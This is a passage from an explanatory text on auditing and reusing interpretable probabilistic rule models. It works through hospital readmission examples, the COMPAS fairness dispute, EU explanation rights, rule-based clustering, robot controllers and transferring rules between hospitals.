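| A, L → R | 100 | 0.60 | 100 |
| A → R | 300 | 0.40 | 0 |
| L → R | 400 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ¬A, ¬L → ¬R | 400 | 0.90 | 400 |
| ¬A → ¬R | 700 | 0.89 | 300 |
| ¬L → ¬R | 600 | 0.83 | 200 |

The auditor can use the last column to decide where to start. Deleting A → R would change no prediction, while a mistake in ¬L → ¬R would affect Vera and 199 other patients. The auditor should also compare each law's probability with how often its conclusion holds overall, which is already 0.80 for ¬R.

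Forbidden predicates are easy to find, but proxies take more work. Suppose the hospital must not use ethnicity, and the table records which district each patient lives in. One ethnic group makes up 20 per cent of all patients but 70 per cent of those from one district. The auditor can find this by running PLD with membership of the group as the conclusion. PLD would find the law "lives in this district → belongs to the group" with a probability of 0.70. It could also find combinations of predicates that identify the group when no single predicate does. The auditor needs the patients' ethnicity to run this test, even though the model must not use it.

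### Asking clinicians about 126 rules

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues carried out the fourth and fifth steps on a large scale. They used records of 24,508 intensive care patients, collected at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, to predict which patients would die in hospital. A program called RuleFit turned the branches of boosted trees into about 2,000 rules, then fitted a weighted sum of them with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which left 126 rules. On test patients, RuleFit's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients who died and on those who survived) was 74.4 per cent, compared with 67.3 for a random forest.

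Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then rated the risk of the patients covered by each rule on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They saw the typical values of those patients and of all patients, but not the death rate. The 126 questions took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, then subtracted one rank from the other.

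The two rankings mostly agreed. The researchers investigated the largest differences and found several causes.

One was a coding problem. Patients with a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness, died less often than clinicians expected. The database gave the lowest score to patients with a breathing tube, because nobody could assess them. Among patients with a score below 8, 28 per cent of those without a tube died, compared with 19 per cent of those with one.

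Another disagreement concerned the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, but some rules linked it to a higher risk. The ratio was missing for 54 per cent of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Two of the rules applied only to ratios above 336.67 and 342.3, just over the average, so they covered only patients whose ratio had been measured. About 60 per cent of the patients with a measurement had a breathing tube, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, 13 per cent of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6 per cent of those without. The rules were therefore partly identifying patients with breathing tubes, which the table did not record.

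In other cases, the clinicians were wrong. They overestimated the risk of patients over 80 who were otherwise fairly healthy, and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea or bilirubin. A disagreement can therefore reveal a fault in the data or a gap in the experts' knowledge, and the auditor has to find out which before deleting anything.

The researchers then tested what happens if a program automatically removes the rules on which clinicians and data disagree most. They refitted the weights of the remaining rules and tested the models on three sets of patients:

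| Test patients | Effect of removing the most disputed rules |
|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the original data | worse |
| The original patients after the database team recoded some variables | better |
| New patients from 2008 to 2012 | better |

Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made performance on the recoded and later data fall again, presumably because the model had become too simple. Models with a somewhat larger set of agreed rules did better. When tested on the newer database, they reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models with all 126 rules needed about 800. This advantage disappeared when the training patients also came from the newer database.

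The figure of 400 is a little misleading, because the program needed those patients only to fit the weights. It had already found the rules in a much larger training set. All the patients came from one hospital, so the study does not show that the filter would help at another.

Gennatas and colleagues also describe a milder version that keeps disputed rules but makes it harder for them to get large weights. In its general form, the program minimises

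prediction error + λ × Σ (|Δₖ| ÷ sₖ) × |cₖ|

where cₖ is the weight of rule k, Δₖ is the difference between its two ranks, and sₖ measures how much the clinicians disagreed among themselves. A rule gets a large penalty if the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the data. The number λ determines how much their opinion counts, and at zero the program ignores it.

Validation data from the same source as the training data contain the same coding errors and treatment habits, which makes it difficult both to choose λ and to test an edited model. With enough data, the λ that scores best on such a validation set will be zero. Deleting the asthma rule would probably have made the pneumonia model less accurate on its own test set, because the asthma patients in that set had also received intensive care. An auditor should therefore expect a correct repair to lower the score on old data, and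 should test the model on patients from another hospital or a later period.

### A rule list for predicting arrests

COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, is much harder to audit because its formula is secret. The CORELS list that Rudin contrasts with it comes from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
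2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can audit this list in a minute. It uses the defendant's sex, which many people would want to forbid, and it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences. It also predicts arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. A defendant can check whether the court has entered their age and number of offences correctly.

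The list does not mention race, but this does not settle the dispute about fairness. ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS gave a medium or high risk score to 45 per cent of the Black defendants and 23 per cent of the white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

A program's flags can be equally accurate in two groups even though it wrongly flags a larger share of one group. Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the program flags 60 per cent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group, it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who are not rearrested (40 per cent). In the second, it flags 300, including 120 of the 700 who are not rearrested (17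 per cent). This can happen with a model that never uses race, including the CORELS list, so an audit for racial bias has to count errors in each group as well as look for race in the premises.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which supports Rudin's point that courts do not need a secret program to make predictions this accurate. Similar accuracy does not show whether COMPAS uses race or a proxy for it, since equally accurate models can disagree about many defendants. To settle that, the company would have to disclose the formula or let outsiders run the program on altered records.

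### Patterns that an audit can miss

A law describes what happened to past patients under the treatment they received. Whether this is a problem depends on how the law is used. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

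Editing the model can't supply the missing information. Every asthma patient in the pneumonia records had been in hospital, so nobody could calculate how many would have died at home. Setting the asthma weight to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, which is also wrong, and any positive weight is a guess. A trial that sent patients home at random would provide the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical in their 1997 paper. It may be safer to leave the weight alone and tell doctors not to use the model for asthma patients.

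Deleting a law can also achieve very little, because another law may take its place. Suppose a hospital has these records of 1,000 pneumonia patients:

| Group | Patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | 80 | 76 |
| Asthma only | 20 | 19 |
| Wheezing only | 20 | 18 |
| Neither | 880 | 777 |
| All | 1,000 | 890 |

PLD would find the laws "asthma → survives" (0.95) and "wheezing → survives" (0.94). If the auditor deletes the asthma law, PLD uses the wheezing law for 80 of the 100 asthma patients, and their predicted chance of survival falls by only one percentage point. Removing the asthma column and repeating the search would give these 80 patients the same result. The auditor could add a rule that asthma patients die, but because PLD follows the most probable law, the rule would need an absurd probability, above 0.94. This is why, in the last step of the audit, the auditor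 examines the patients as well as the list of laws.

A learner designed to produce short models might include only one of these two laws, since either gives nearly the same predictions. The two possible models could belong to the same Rashomon set. An auditor who saw only the law about wheezing might accept it without thinking of asthma. PLD has an advantage here because it keeps every law it finds that passes its thresholds.

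Even so, an auditor can't object to a law the learner never found. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the rule learner of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers did not notice that both appeared to lower the risk of death until they saw the later additive model. In slides from 2017, Caruana asks what other bad patterns the rule learner had missed. This makes the decision to reject the network look wiser, but it also means the rule learner's list was a less complete check than it must have seemed at the time.

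PLD can miss a law because of its search depth, a threshold or a strict correction for multiple tests. But in the first phase of its search, it computes the probability of every rule with a single predicate, and the auditor could ask for all of these probabilities, including those of rules that the program rejected. A doctor who saw that patients with chest pain died less often than average would probably ask why. Reviewing these rules takes little work, since 50 predicates give only 50 of them for each conclusion, but it would not reveal a danger that appears only in a combination of predicates.

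### What EU legislation requires

People affected by a prediction may have a legal right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

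The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to tell people how a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

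A printout of 500 probabilistic laws would probably fail this test for the same reason a formula would. The hospital could instead tell Oleg that the model predicts he will return because he has been admitted before and lives alone, and that it would predict the opposite if either fact were different. A hospital with a neural network could find out the same thing by running the network on altered copies of his record, so the judgment does not require a readable model. But a surrogate that disagreed with the network about Oleg would not describe the procedure the hospital actually applied.

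The GDPR right applies to decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on a system's output, if they significantly affect someone and the system's use is listed as high-risk in Annex III. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it could cover a pneumonia model that helps an emergency department decide whom to admit. It probably doesn't cover a readmission score that Nikita uses only to choose which patients to phone.

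Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the uses in Annex III, so it is the relevant one for Article 86. However, Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, and lawyers could argue that the right to an explanation already applies. A hospital that uses a triage model would be wise to prepare its explanations now, especially as the GDPR right has not been delayed.

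## Finding structure in the set of laws

An auditor reads laws one at a time, but a program can also analyze how they relate to each other. It can look for features that predict each other, find what determines an object's class, identify parts of a machine that follow the same laws, or define a new predicate from a useful combination of facts. Demin and Ponomaryov call this "meta-analysis". In medicine, a meta-analysis pools several studies of the same question to get a more reliable answer. Here, the program analyzes a single finished set of laws and adds no new evidence, so a law that arose by chance will distort the results.

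### Groups of features

Demin and Ponomaryov use an "agreement measure" to find groups of related features. For a set of predicates F, it is

(sum of the probabilities of laws with premise and conclusion in F) − (sum of the probabilities of laws with only the premise in F)

They call F a cluster if adding or removing any single predicate lowers the measure.

To calculate it for the hospital table, we need laws about every predicate, including A and L. If we use only positive predicates and leave out laws with an empty premise, there are five such laws.

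| Law | Probability |
|---|---|
| A → R | 0.40 |
| L → R | 0.25 |
| A, L → R | 0.60 |
| R → A | 0.60 |
| R → L | 0.50 |

M does not appear in any law. No law leads from A to L either, because only a third of patients with an earlier admission live alone, compared with 40 per cent of all patients.

All five laws have their premise and conclusion in {A, L, R}, so the set's measure is 2.35. Without L, only A → R and R → A remain inside the set, for a total of 1.00. R → L now has its premise in the set and its conclusion outside, which subtracts 0.50. The last column of the next table shows the measure if laws with an empty premise count too.

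| Set | Measure | With empty-premise laws |
|---|---|---|
| A, L, R | 2.35 | 2.75 |
| A, R | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| L, R | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| A, L | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| A, L, M, R | 2.35 | 3.75 |

Removing any predicate from {A, L, R} lowers the measure, but adding M leaves it at 2.35, so the set doesn't meet the strict definition of a cluster. {A, L, M, R} doesn't meet it either, because removing M doesn't lower the measure. A single irrelevant column can therefore keep a program from finding the group, although the program could avoid this by choosing the smaller set when two sets tie.

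Demin and Ponomaryov's definition does count laws with an empty premise, which makes the problem worse. Every set contains the empty premise, so ∅ → M (0.50) counts against any set without M and in favour of any set with it. Adding M to {A, L, R} raises the measure by 1.00, and {A, L, M, R} becomes a cluster. Any other irrelevant predicate that is true of at least one patient would join for the same reason. So would ¬M if the vocabulary included it, although no patient can have both M and ¬M.

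Even without these laws, a small chance difference in the data can change the measure a lot. Suppose 102 of the 200 readmitted patients took many medicines, instead of 100. M → R (0.204) and R → M (0.51) would then meet the definition of a law. Ignoring any longer laws, the measure of {A, L, R} would fall to 1.84, while that of {A, L, M, R} would rise to 3.06. This happens because the measure adds each law's whole probability, however little the premise contributes to it. A significance test would remove both laws, so testing matters even more here than in prediction.

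Features in the same group do not necessarily occur together. A and L are grouped because both are connected with readmission, but each makes the other slightly less likely, and only 60 of the 1,000 patients have all three features. Demin and Ponomaryov nevertheless say this analysis is meant to find "deeply correlated features".

The method then calculates the measure for each object's own features, using only the laws that hold within a cluster, and groups objects with similar results. If we treat {A, L, R} as a cluster, a readmitted patient with A and L gets 2.35. A patient with A and L who stayed out of hospital gets −1.25, lower than the 0 for a patient with none of the three features. Demin and Ponomaryov do not specify how similar the results must be.

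### Probabilistic formal concepts

A second way to group features starts from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of objects and yes-or-no features. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of features, where the features are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the features. *Enhancing Actionable Formal Concept Identification with Base-Equivalent Conceptual-Relevance* (2023) gives an example from a table of shop purchases, in which transactions 1, 3 and 5 are the only ones that contain all of products b, c, g, h and i, and have no other product in common.

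This definition allows no exceptions, so it tends to produce too many concepts. Every combination of A, L, M and R occurs in at least one hospital patient, so all 16 sets of these predicates belong to formal concepts. Researchers often rank concepts by a stability index, the share of subsets of a concept's objects that have the same features in common as the full set. This doesn't help here, because all 16 concepts have a stability of almost exactly 1. The index measures whether a concept would remain if some patients were removed, not whether its features predict each other.

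Vityaev, Demin and Ponomaryov introduced a probabilistic version in *Probabilistic generalization of formal concepts* (2012). According to *Brain Principles Programming*, the program starts with some features and repeatedly adds everything that the maximally specific laws predict from them, until nothing new appears. The features in the resulting "fixed point" form the concept.

In the hospital table, again without empty-premise laws, the program can start from A and L and add R. It can also start from R alone and add A and L, because R → A and R → L are the maximally specific laws about A and L. Both routes end at {A, L, R}, and leaving out M is an improvement on the agreement measure.

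But the concept describes many of its members badly. It includes every patient whose features can lead to the fixed point, which means all 200 readmitted patients and the 40 others with both A and L. Only 60 of these 240 patients have all three features. Among the readmitted patients, 60 per cent had an earlier admission and 50 per cent live alone, but 40 patients have neither feature. Only 30 per cent have both, so a doctor who took {A, L, R} to describe the typical readmitted patient would be wrong about most of them.

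*Brain Principles Programming* cites a theorem from the 2012 paper that every ordinary formal concept is contained in a probabilistic one, so the new concepts merge the old ones without splitting them. For real samples, the program adds or removes features one at a time to raise the consistency score described earlier for resolving contradictions between laws. This score is similar to the agreement measure but treats missing information differently. The set {A, L} gets −1.25 on the agreement measure because R is absent, while the consistency score would subtract something only if the set contained ¬R, which is more sensible when a patient's outcome is not yet known.

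*Brain Principles Programming* gives two examples. In the first, the researchers described 12 digit shapes by 24 features, made 30 copies of each and shuffled them. The program found 55,089 laws and exactly 12 fixed points, one per shape. The laws used in a fixed point hold for all the digits, and only their combination identifies one shape. This illustrates the idea well but is a very easy test, since the copies were identical and a program that listed the distinct rows would also have found 12.

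The second example used 36 characteristics of 2,784 social network users and produced 21 types. One is a married woman who lives in her home town, puts family first and dislikes smoking and alcohol. Another is an unmarried man, possibly a teenager, who cares most about self-development. The 21 descriptions are easy to read and much more manageable than thousands of laws. But the researchers do not report whether the same types appear in a second sample of users or with another clustering method.

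Martynovich and Vityaev compared these concepts with a deep-learning method on a language-processing task, using data from UMLS, a large collection of medical terms. They report that their method was no less accurate and that its laws explained the results.

### Reading laws backwards

Demin and Ponomaryov also want to find the features that an object must have to be assigned to a class, which they call abductive classification. They don't give a procedure, but for PLD it could work like this:

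1. Collect the laws that have the class as their conclusion.
2. Discard those that never decide a prediction because a stronger law always applies.
3. List the premises of the rest. An object needs to satisfy one of them.

As the audit of the hospital table showed, A → R and L → R never determine a prediction. This leaves A, L → R, so PLD predicts readmission only for patients with both features.

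They "must" have both only for the model to make that prediction, since 140 of the 200 patients who actually returned lacked at least one. Reading A → R backwards also differs from using the law R → A. A → R has a probability of 0.40, the share of patients with an earlier admission who were readmitted, while R → A has a probability of 0.60, the share of readmitted patients who had an earlier admission.

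Other researchers have developed related explanations that don't depend on PLD. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) writes a sufficient reason as a rule and then widens its conditions from single values to sets of values. For example, "takes seven medicines" could become "takes between five and nine medicines". A patient can then see how much the number could change without affecting the prediction.

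*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes another variant, which looks for at most k features that lead to the same prediction with a probability of at least τ. This can shorten explanations, sometimes too much. PLD predicts "not readmitted" for 900 of the 1,000 hospital patients, so with τ = 0.90 the empty set would explain every such prediction.

None of these methods shows what would happen if someone changed the patient's circumstances. Vera has had an earlier admission, so PLD would predict her readmission if she lived alone. But suppose age explains the whole difference between patients like Oleg and patients like Vera. The next table divides the 300 patients with an earlier admission by age.

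| Patients with an earlier admission | Over 80 | Of these, readmitted | 80 or under | Of these, readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Live with others | 40 | 28 (70%) | 160 | 32 (20%) |

The totals are still 60 of 100 returning in the first row and 60 of 200 in the second. But within each age group, living alone makes no difference. Patients who live alone return more often only because more of them are over 80. If Oleg moved in with his sister, the model's prediction would change but his actual risk would stay the same.

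An age column would reveal this, since adding L to a rule that already contains "earlier admission" and "over 80" would no longer raise the rule's probability. But the hospital can't record every such factor. To find out whether company at home prevents readmissions, it could offer regular home visits to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the others.

### Symmetry between parts

A set of laws is symmetric if swapping two predicates everywhere leaves the set unchanged. The earlier example of two medicines with the same effect has this property. Its longest laws are S, T → R and ¬S, ¬T → R, both with probability 0.50, and S, ¬T → ¬R and ¬S, T → ¬R, both with probability 0.90. Swapping S and T leaves the first two laws unchanged and turns the other two into each other. A pharmacist could see from this that the medicines are interchangeable in this table. In real data the probabilities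 would rarely match exactly, so a program would need to allow small differences.

Demin uses symmetry in robotics to reduce the amount of learning. Demin (2017), in *Logical-probabilistic method for controlling modular robots*, considers robots built from several similar parts. Each part has a controller, which Demin calls a "logical neuron", although it uses rules instead of weights. The rules have the form

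P(i), X₁(i), …, Xₘ(i), Y(i) → r

where i is the number of the part, the X predicates describe its inputs, Y is its action and r is the average reward, such as the robot's speed. The optional predicate P restricts the rule to one particular part. A rule counts as a law if its average reward is higher than that of every sub-rule.

The search starts without P and looks for rules that apply to all parts. It adds P only where this raises the reward. Suppose a snake-like robot has five joints, each with ten input predicates and four actions. There are 40 possible rules with one input and one action if the joints share them, but 200 if each joint has its own. Each movement also provides data about the shared rules from all five joints, although these data are not independent because the joints move together and get the same reward.

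Demin tested the method on four simulated robots. The snake learned to move forward in waves, and a robot with twelve legs learned to walk. A trunk-like arm with five segments learned to catch every target within its reach, although it could sense only whether the target was to the left or right and nearer or farther. The fourth robot had some legs that moved only horizontally and others that moved only vertically. It learned to lift itself with the vertical legs while the horizontal ones swung forward, which was the only way it could move efficiently.

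In these experiments, the researcher built the similarity into the rule language before learning started, so the program didn't discover it by analysing a finished set of laws. Demin and Ponomaryov promise that kind of discovery in their list of advantages.

In *Adaptive Control of Modular Robots with Arbitrarily Specified Design*, Demin (2019) gives a later version of the program a description of how the robot's modules connect. Its predicates refer to groups of modules, for example "all modules in this group turn left", and the search begins with simple strategies for single groups. Demin tested it on 23 simulated robots with ten modules each, all flat and symmetrical around a spine. Every robot learned to move forward, in 1,000 to 5,000 steps. A person still has to choose the basic predicates, which limits the gaits the program can find, but the same predicates can now be used for a whole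 class of robots.

Neither study includes a run without shared rules, so we can't tell how much of the learning speed came from symmetry. Demin acknowledges that the advantage disappears as the share of similar parts falls. The advantage also doesn't require explicit rules, since other researchers have evolved neural controllers for legged robots that walk faster when the controllers exploit symmetry.

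### Turning intermediate steps into predicates

The most ambitious use of the laws is to extend the vocabulary. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) describes an agent that learns by trial and error on a 25 by 25 grid containing items of one, two or three types. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and its goal is to collect an item of the highest type. It can collect a type 2 item only after one of type 1, and a type 3 item only after one of type 2.

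Nine sensors show the contents of the agent's own cell and the eight around it, and a tenth shows whether it has just picked something up. No sensor shows what it collected earlier. When an item of type 3 is directly in front of the agent, moving forward therefore sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and at first the agent has no predicate to explain the difference.

The agent learns in five steps:

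1. It acts at random and records each situation, action and result.
2. It searches the record for probabilistic laws, such as "type 1 item on the right, turn right → type 1 item in front".
3. It links laws backwards from the goal to form plans. A plan's score is the product of its laws' probabilities.
4. It looks for earlier situations that make its best plans more likely to succeed, and creates a predicate for each one it finds.
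5. It learns the laws and plans again with the new predicates.

Suppose the agent has moved towards a type 3 item 100 times and collected it 30 times, always after collecting a type 2 item. The plan's success rate is 0.30 overall, but 1.00 when the agent already had a type 2 item. In the experiments, a candidate predicate had to raise the success rate by at least 0.20, so the agent would add this one, which Demin and Ponomaryov named HasType2. Its definition is readable because it consists of known sensor readings from an earlier time: "a type 2 item in the agent's cell, and something picked up".

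Plans can combine steps that the agent has never performed in a row, so the agent needs less experience. When the program chooses new predicates, however, it counts only the sequences the agent has actually completed.

Demin and Ponomaryov measured how many goals the agent reached per 1,000 actions, averaged over ten runs. With one item type, the agent did well after 100 random actions and needed no new predicates. With two or three types, it started with 2,000 random actions. On the three-type grid, they compared the full agent with a version that could create only one subgoal predicate. The restricted agent did poorly, while the full agent did well after its first round of learning. This is evidence that the additional predicates help, at least in a world where every goal has a fixed series of intermediate steps.

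The authors call these results preliminary and admit several limits:

- Performance was unstable, because the agent wandered at random when no suitable item was within range of its sensors.
- The agent can't lose a subgoal once it has achieved it, and subgoals can't conflict with each other.
- It tends to prefer a common subgoal over a rare one that would lead to the goal faster.
- If it starts in an unusual part of the grid, it can learn faulty laws and keep using them for a long time.

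The rules were also very simple, since the search allowed only one sensor predicate per premise. Finding new predicates could take a lot of computation in a richer world, because the algorithm as written tries every combination of sensor readings that occurred in the record. Ten sensors give up to 1,024 combinations for each recorded situation, and 20 would give up to over a million.

*Deep learning of adaptive control systems based on a logical-probabilistic approach* (Demin, 2021) presents an earlier version of this agent and tests it on a similar three-stage task. Demin argues that the explicit form of the laws made it possible to extract subgoals automatically. The explicit form clearly makes the subgoals easier to read, but neural networks can find subgoals too. In their review of earlier work, Demin and Ponomaryov describe a two-level network in which a "manager" learns to set intermediate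 goals for a "worker", but they did not compare their agent with it.

### Tests by other researchers

Researchers outside the group have shown some interest in formal concepts. A database of mathematical research links the 2012 paper on their probabilistic generalization to later work on privacy, random tables and probabilistic attributes. Judging by their titles, the later papers are mostly theoretical and don't appear to test whether the concepts can be used to find useful groups in real data.

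There seem to be no independent tests of the agreement measure, the robot controllers or the subgoal agent. The Russian mathematics portal Math-Net.Ru lists only one paper that cites Demin's 2021 study, although such counts are often incomplete. The robots and the agent have worked only in simulations that the group designed.

Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Demin could repeat the robot experiments with separate rules for each part and compare the learning times. The clustering methods could be tested on public datasets whose groups are known, with a few random columns added to see whether those columns end up in the clusters.

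## Reusing laws on new datasets

Demin and Ponomaryov write that people can reuse learned laws to build PLD models for other datasets, an approach called transfer learning. They do not describe a procedure for this or report a test of it. A hospital can copy a law such as A, L → R from another hospital without changing it, but the law may not hold if their patients differ.

A hospital that wants to reuse another hospital's laws could proceed like this:

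1. Match the predicates. For each predicate in the old laws, find or build one with the same meaning in the new data.
2. Copy the laws whose predicates all have a match.
3. Count the coverage and probability of each copied law, and of its sub-rules, in the new data.
4. Check whether each rule still meets the definition of a law and passes a significance test.
5. Keep the laws that pass, with their new probabilities. Refine those that a local predicate improves, and drop the rest.

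### The same law at a second hospital

Suppose a second hospital has records of 500 patients.

| Group | Patients | Readmitted | Share | Share at the first hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and L | 40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| A without L | 95 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| L without A | 155 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 210 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| All | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If the law A, L → R had a probability of 0.60 here too, we would expect 24 of the 40 patients with A and L to return, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.60 × 0.40), or about 3.1. Only 14 returned, more than three standard deviations below that. If the probability were 0.60, a number this low would occur by chance about once in 800 tries. The hospital should therefore replace 0.60 with its own figure of 0.35, although with only 40 patients, the true share could easily be anywhere between 0.22 and 0.50.

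The choice of predicates and the direction of their effects may still carry over. The next table compares each copied law with its most probable sub-rule, using Fisher's test on the new data.

| Law | First hospital | Second hospital | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → R | 0.40 | 0.21 | below 0.0001 |
| L → R | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| A, L → R | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.014 |

All three rules still meet the definition of a law. Because the second hospital tested only three rules, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017, and A, L → R passes. If the hospital had searched its own records for rules with up to two of 50 predicates, the cut-off would have been 0.00004, and it would have missed this law. The first hospital has already done the search, so the second needs far fewer patients to confirm the result. L → R fails, so the second hospital could drop it or wait for more data.

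The hospital has to update all the probabilities together. If it changed A, L → R to 0.35 but left A → R at 0.40, the longer rule would no longer be a law, and PLD would use A → R for patients like Oleg.

Even with the right probabilities, PLD could make bad predictions here. Apart from the fallback with an empty premise, no law about staying out of hospital applies to patients with both A and L. PLD would therefore use a law with a probability of 0.35 to predict that all 40 will return, and it would be wrong about 26 of them. The hospital can avoid this by using the probability as a risk score instead of predicting a class.

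### Why the probability changed

The reason the old probability failed cannot be determined from the count of 14 out of 40 alone, because several causes would produce the same count. These causes require different corrections.

The second hospital may simply have fewer readmissions. If readmitted patients have the same mix of features in both hospitals, and so do the others, we can correct a probability p by converting it to odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

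new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

For A, L → R, this gives odds of 1.5 × (0.111 ÷ 0.25) = 0.67, or a probability of 0.40. We would then expect 16 of the 40 patients to return, and chance could easily explain the difference between 16 and 14.

This kind of change is called label shift. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, estimate the new overall rate from cases whose outcomes are not yet known. A simple calculation shows why this is possible. A and L occur together in 30 per cent of the first hospital's readmitted patients and in 5 per cent of the others. At the second hospital they occur together in 8 per cent of all patients, which fits a readmission rate of 12 per cent, close to the actual 10. Zhang and Batista's method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, so it can help a network as much as a set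 of laws.

The second hospital may also record a predicate differently. Suppose it counts day visits as admissions, and 21 of the 40 patients had only day visits. With the first hospital's rates, we would expect 19 × 0.60 + 21 × 0.13 ≈ 14 readmissions. The law would still hold, so the hospital should correct the predicate and leave the probability unchanged. Software can help to match columns. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) explain in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* that some pretrained networks use column names as part of their input, so they can connect "serum creatinine" with "creatinine level". But two columns called "earlier admission" can still record different things.

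The law may instead depend on a correlation that existed only at the first hospital. In the earlier example, where age explained the whole effect of living alone, 80 of the 100 patients with A and L were over 80. Suppose only 12 of the 40 at the second hospital are over 80, perhaps because many students live nearby. We would then expect 12 × 0.70 + 28 × 0.20 = 14 readmissions. L would not help predict readmission there, and the hospital should transfer a law about earlier admission and age instead.

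Patients with neither A nor L help to separate these explanations, because they also returned half as often as at the first hospital. Counting day visits as admissions would not explain that, but a lower overall rate or a younger population would. The hospital therefore has to look at the patients' ages before it chooses a repair.

### Transfer rule learning for biomarkers

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have tested rule transfer on real biomarker data. Even the choice of predicates is unreliable in this field. Two breast cancer studies from the 2000s selected 70 and 76 genes, with only three in common. Each study's genes predicted less well on the other study's patients.

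*Transfer learning of classification rules for biomarker discovery and verification* (2011), by Ganchev and colleagues, compares two kinds of transfer. One copies whole rules, such as "gene 1 high → cancer", into the search on the new dataset. The other copies only a rule's structure and fills in the values from the new data. On three pairs of datasets, copying whole rules gave better predictions than learning from the new dataset alone, especially when the old dataset was larger. It also outperformed merging the two datasets.

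Ganchev (2011) extended the test to 13 pairs in a doctoral thesis, *Transfer rule learning for biomarker discovery and verification from related data sets*. Transfer raised accuracy twice as often as it lowered it. Ganchev also found it important to preserve the relationship between a marker's values and the disease, which suggests that the direction of an effect is worth transferring.

The same method did less well in a later study. Ogoe, Visweswaran and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge transfer via classification rules using functional mapping for integrative modeling*, used seven datasets each on brain cancer, prostate cancer and a lung disease. They report results for three target datasets, with transfer from each of the six other datasets on the same disease. ROC-AUC rose in 3 of these 18 transfers, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 7, and there was no way to tell in advance which source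 would help. When they picked the best source for each target after seeing the results, the average ROC-AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.77 without transfer, but picking the best of six noisy results would raise the average even if transfer were useless.

Their improved version groups genes by biological function. A rule about the gene TP53 can then suggest a rule about CASP6, because both play a part in programmed cell death. The program tries the new gene with every combination of value and class, so it transfers which genes to examine but not the direction of the effect. This version averaged 0.86 and did better than learning without transfer on 18 of the 20 datasets. However, the two largest gains came from datasets of only 29 and 12 people. The program also selects genes from the target dataset before it learns the rules, and if that step included the test patients, the scores are too high.

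### Testing on patients from elsewhere

In these experiments, the program learns from the new dataset as well as the old one. In external validation, researchers instead fix a finished model, including its cut-offs and probabilities, and test it on patients from another place. The comparison of 14 readmissions with the expected 24 is an external validation of one law. Clinical decision rules, the short checklists that doctors use at the bedside, need the same test before a new hospital adopts them.

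*Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* warns that researchers generally overestimate a classifier's performance when they test it on its training data, and can do so even when they repeatedly train on all patients but one and test on the one left out. Laws are prone to the same problem because the search selects them for their high probability in one sample. It is therefore normal for a law to have a somewhat lower probability at another hospital, even if the patients there are no different.

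Testing laws on randomly chosen patients is not enough to show that they work at new hospitals if those patients come from the same hospitals as the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced BeyondArena, keeps all records from one group, such as a hospital, together in either the training set or the test set. In two example datasets, splitting at random instead drastically changed the ranking of the models. A developer with data from ten hospitals should therefore hold back entire hospitals for testing.

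### How networks reuse what they have learned

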